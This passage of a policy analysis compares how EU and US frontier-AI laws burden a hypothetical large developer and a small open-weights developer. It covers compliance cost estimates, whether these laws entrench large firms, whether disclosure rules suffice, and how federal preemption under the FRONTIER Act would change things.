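Officials have estimated parts of this burden. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, which it estimated would take all affected companies together 5,000 hours a year. It thought that no more than 15 companies were above its thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or some $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, which is 0.002 per cent of A's revenue. The hours are a forecast of staff time that nobody could check against actual figures, because the reports were never required.

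A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated the cost of a different duty, which is to run a quality management system for high-risk AI such as software that screens job applicants. It estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up the system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The researchers mainly broke each duty into tasks and multiplied the hours for each task by wages. A safety framework involves similar work, though the study did not cover frontier models. The higher setup figure is roughly 2 per cent of B's annual revenue and 0.01 per cent of A's.

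Both estimates cover paperwork and internal procedures, but not laboratory trials with volunteers, months of outside attacks on a model's filters, or a delayed release. The hypothetical $20 million test would cost 0.7 per cent of A's annual revenue and all of B's. If a duty to evaluate a model requires a test of that kind, B cannot comply without an investor or a subsidy. B could easily comply if a few weeks of automated questions were enough, but they would provide much less evidence about pathogen risks.

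The Act's recitals call for simplified compliance for small companies, which reduces B's burden by requiring less evidence. Part of that burden then shifts to the public, who bear a risk that no one has examined. A government that wanted the same evidence from both companies could instead run B's test itself, at a cost to taxpayers of $20 million. Whether this is worth the money again depends on how likely a model of B's size is to be dangerous.

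B could also avoid the EU, for example by writing a licence that clearly excludes distribution and use there. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that built the model into a product for the EU market anyway would then count as the model's provider and take on the duties. That company might be smaller than B and know nothing about how B trained the model. Europeans would lose a free model but remain exposed to misuse of it by people elsewhere.

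The loss from a hold falls on different people in the two cases. The running example assumed that the developer bears a third of this loss and users bear the rest. B's share would probably be much smaller, because people who run its model on their own machines pay it nothing. Those people, including start-ups that cannot afford A's prices, would bear most of the loss. A has more profit to lose, but it can recover some of that from its customers unless a rival is selling something similar.

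A company's compliance budget does not include the harm bystanders suffer when regulation fails to stop a dangerous model. Bystanders also have the least say of everyone involved in whether anyone tests the model.

### Do such burdens entrench large firms?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that large companies can absorb fixed costs that would ruin small ones, so rules written to control the leaders end up protecting them. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. In 2022 Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by about half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers in the first week, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

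The privacy law applied to small companies as well as large ones, but most frontier AI laws don't apply to small companies. This is the main argument that Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes for the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). He says it covers only a handful of companies and lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

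He is right about B. The American regimes favour it on direct costs, since it pays nothing under any of them while its much larger competitor pays for frameworks, reports and perhaps audits.

A threshold can still discourage growth. French firms face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees, and in 2016 Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many had stopped just short of that number. B would meet its first American threshold if its next model used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. In California it would then have only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer until its revenue passed $500 million. By then, even $2 million a year of extra work would be 0.4 per cent of revenue, a much gentler step than the French one.

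The federal bill is harsher in one respect because its daily penalties are not lower for smaller companies. Twenty days of a single reporting violation could cost B a year's revenue. A revenue-based cap on penalties for the lowest tier would fix this without weakening the duty.

Large companies may gain more from shaping the rules than from the fixed costs. CSIS finds that state bills that matched industry practice became law while stricter ones failed, and that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views on each framework. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little to change when the law requires one. The circle of experts is also small. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to Cal OES. These moves may only reflect how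 few people know the subject, but they give a company like B, which has no policy staff, reason to doubt that anyone considered its situation.

Even so, compliance is a small part of what separates the two companies. Repealing all five regimes would not give B the money to train a model like A's. A spends about $4 billion a year on AI. If all the duties in the table together cost it $50 million a year, several hundred times the Commerce Department's figure for reporting, that would be 1.25 per cent of its AI spending.

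The entrenchment argument is much stronger against a duty to prove safety before release, if that duty also covers companies like B. B would need $20 million for the test and enough savings to operate without sales while officials considered the result. If B gave up, its users would have to turn to companies like A, which can raise prices, change terms and see how customers use the model. People who worry about concentrated power therefore have a good reason to want an exception for open weights. But open weights are also the only kind of release that nobody can undo. A narrow duty, such as a publicly funded pathogen test for any model above 10^25 operations whose developer plans to publish the weights, would protect bystanders without requiring B to run a full safety programme.

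### Is disclosure enough?

A different complaint about A's position in California is that the law requires too little of large companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a developer could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and face "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". The group adds that a company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

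John Bailey takes the other side in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and says it also holds developers to safety commitments. Anthropic's experience with its three-month testing rule gives his view some support, because a legislature would have taken much longer to correct the same mistake.

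ARI judges SB 53 as a permanent national standard, while Bailey judges disclosure as a first step, so they disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about a company that has already found the danger.

Suppose A runs the better test, the test flags its model, and the chance of danger rises to 14 per cent. The expected harm is now $2.8 billion, and a three-month hold that removed the danger would cost $300 million, of which A would bear $100 million. If A promised in its framework to hold flagged models, California can fine it for breaking that promise. If A promised only to consider the result carefully, it may publish a summary of its assessment and release the model the same day.

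A might hold the model anyway to avoid being sued. With $3 billion to lose, it would expect to pay $420 million in damages if victims always won. But if they could prove their case only one time in five, it would expect to pay only $84 million, less than the profit it would lose by waiting. Bad publicity might make up the difference if readers understood the summary.

ARI is right about this case, and the remedy does not require the detailed rules that Bailey distrusts. A legislature could add one sentence requiring a developer whose own assessment finds more than a stated level of risk to reduce the risk below that level before release, by whatever means it chooses. But Developer A would then have a reason to avoid finding the risk, so the law would also have to specify the test.

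ARI presented the RAISE Act's requirement for reasonable safeguards and its ban on unreasonably risky releases as the better model, but New York has since dropped the ban. Illinois has added the outside check on compliance that ARI found missing in California. The FRONTIER Act would meet two more of ARI's requests by adding minimum standards for frameworks and an emergency power. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards.

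### How federal preemption would change the allocation

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year version in a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft's wording could displace all three state frontier laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but advised against passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

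The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan says that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, such as negligence law, and regulate how people use AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a company and a state could dispute whether an existing duty is "new".

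In A's case, the exchange would give the public more protection than it has now. A would no longer answer to three states, but it would have to undergo a federal audit and continuing assessment by a verifier, and obey emergency orders, or face penalties that grow each day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive A's reports and could sue for those penalties themselves.

The public would be worse off with a middle-sized company, such as the developer in the earlier comparison of thresholds that earns $800 million a year and counts as large in California but not under the federal bill. That developer would no longer have to publish and follow a safety framework. It would only have to report on each model and report incidents.

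B would owe nothing before or after. But if its model proved dangerous, California could no longer respond by extending its disclosure and reporting rules to smaller models. The under secretary could not lower the federal threshold either, so Congress would have to act. A state might still be able to pass more demanding rules, such as requiring safeguards or reviving New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, because those rules do not concern transparency, audits or incident reports.

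Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot work under fifty different sets of rules. Thierer told the House subcommittee in 2025 that nearly 50 AI bills were pending in California and over 130 in New York, and that one or two large states would in effect set policy for the whole country. This concern is fair for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier models, where three states have passed very similar laws. Developer A could write one framework for all three, report every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline, or sooner if lives are at risk, and hire the auditor that Illinois requires. Even under federal preemption, it would still have to satisfy the EU, whose rules Congress cannot preempt.

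CSIS sees the states as a testing ground and thinks Congress should use the results. Preemption would end most of that testing just as results begin to arrive, because New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and California's first public summary of incidents is due the same month.

Congress could reduce duplication without preempting all state law. SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's own. Congress could extend that idea by exempting a company from a state duty only while it meets a federal duty that is at least as strict. A would then follow one set of rules, the middle-sized company would keep its Californian framework, and states could still act on a model like B's.

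The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers, and the EPA's record suggests that agencies miss such deadlines. If state duties ended on the day the president signed the bill, A could spend those months under neither state duties nor finished federal rules. A drafter can prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.
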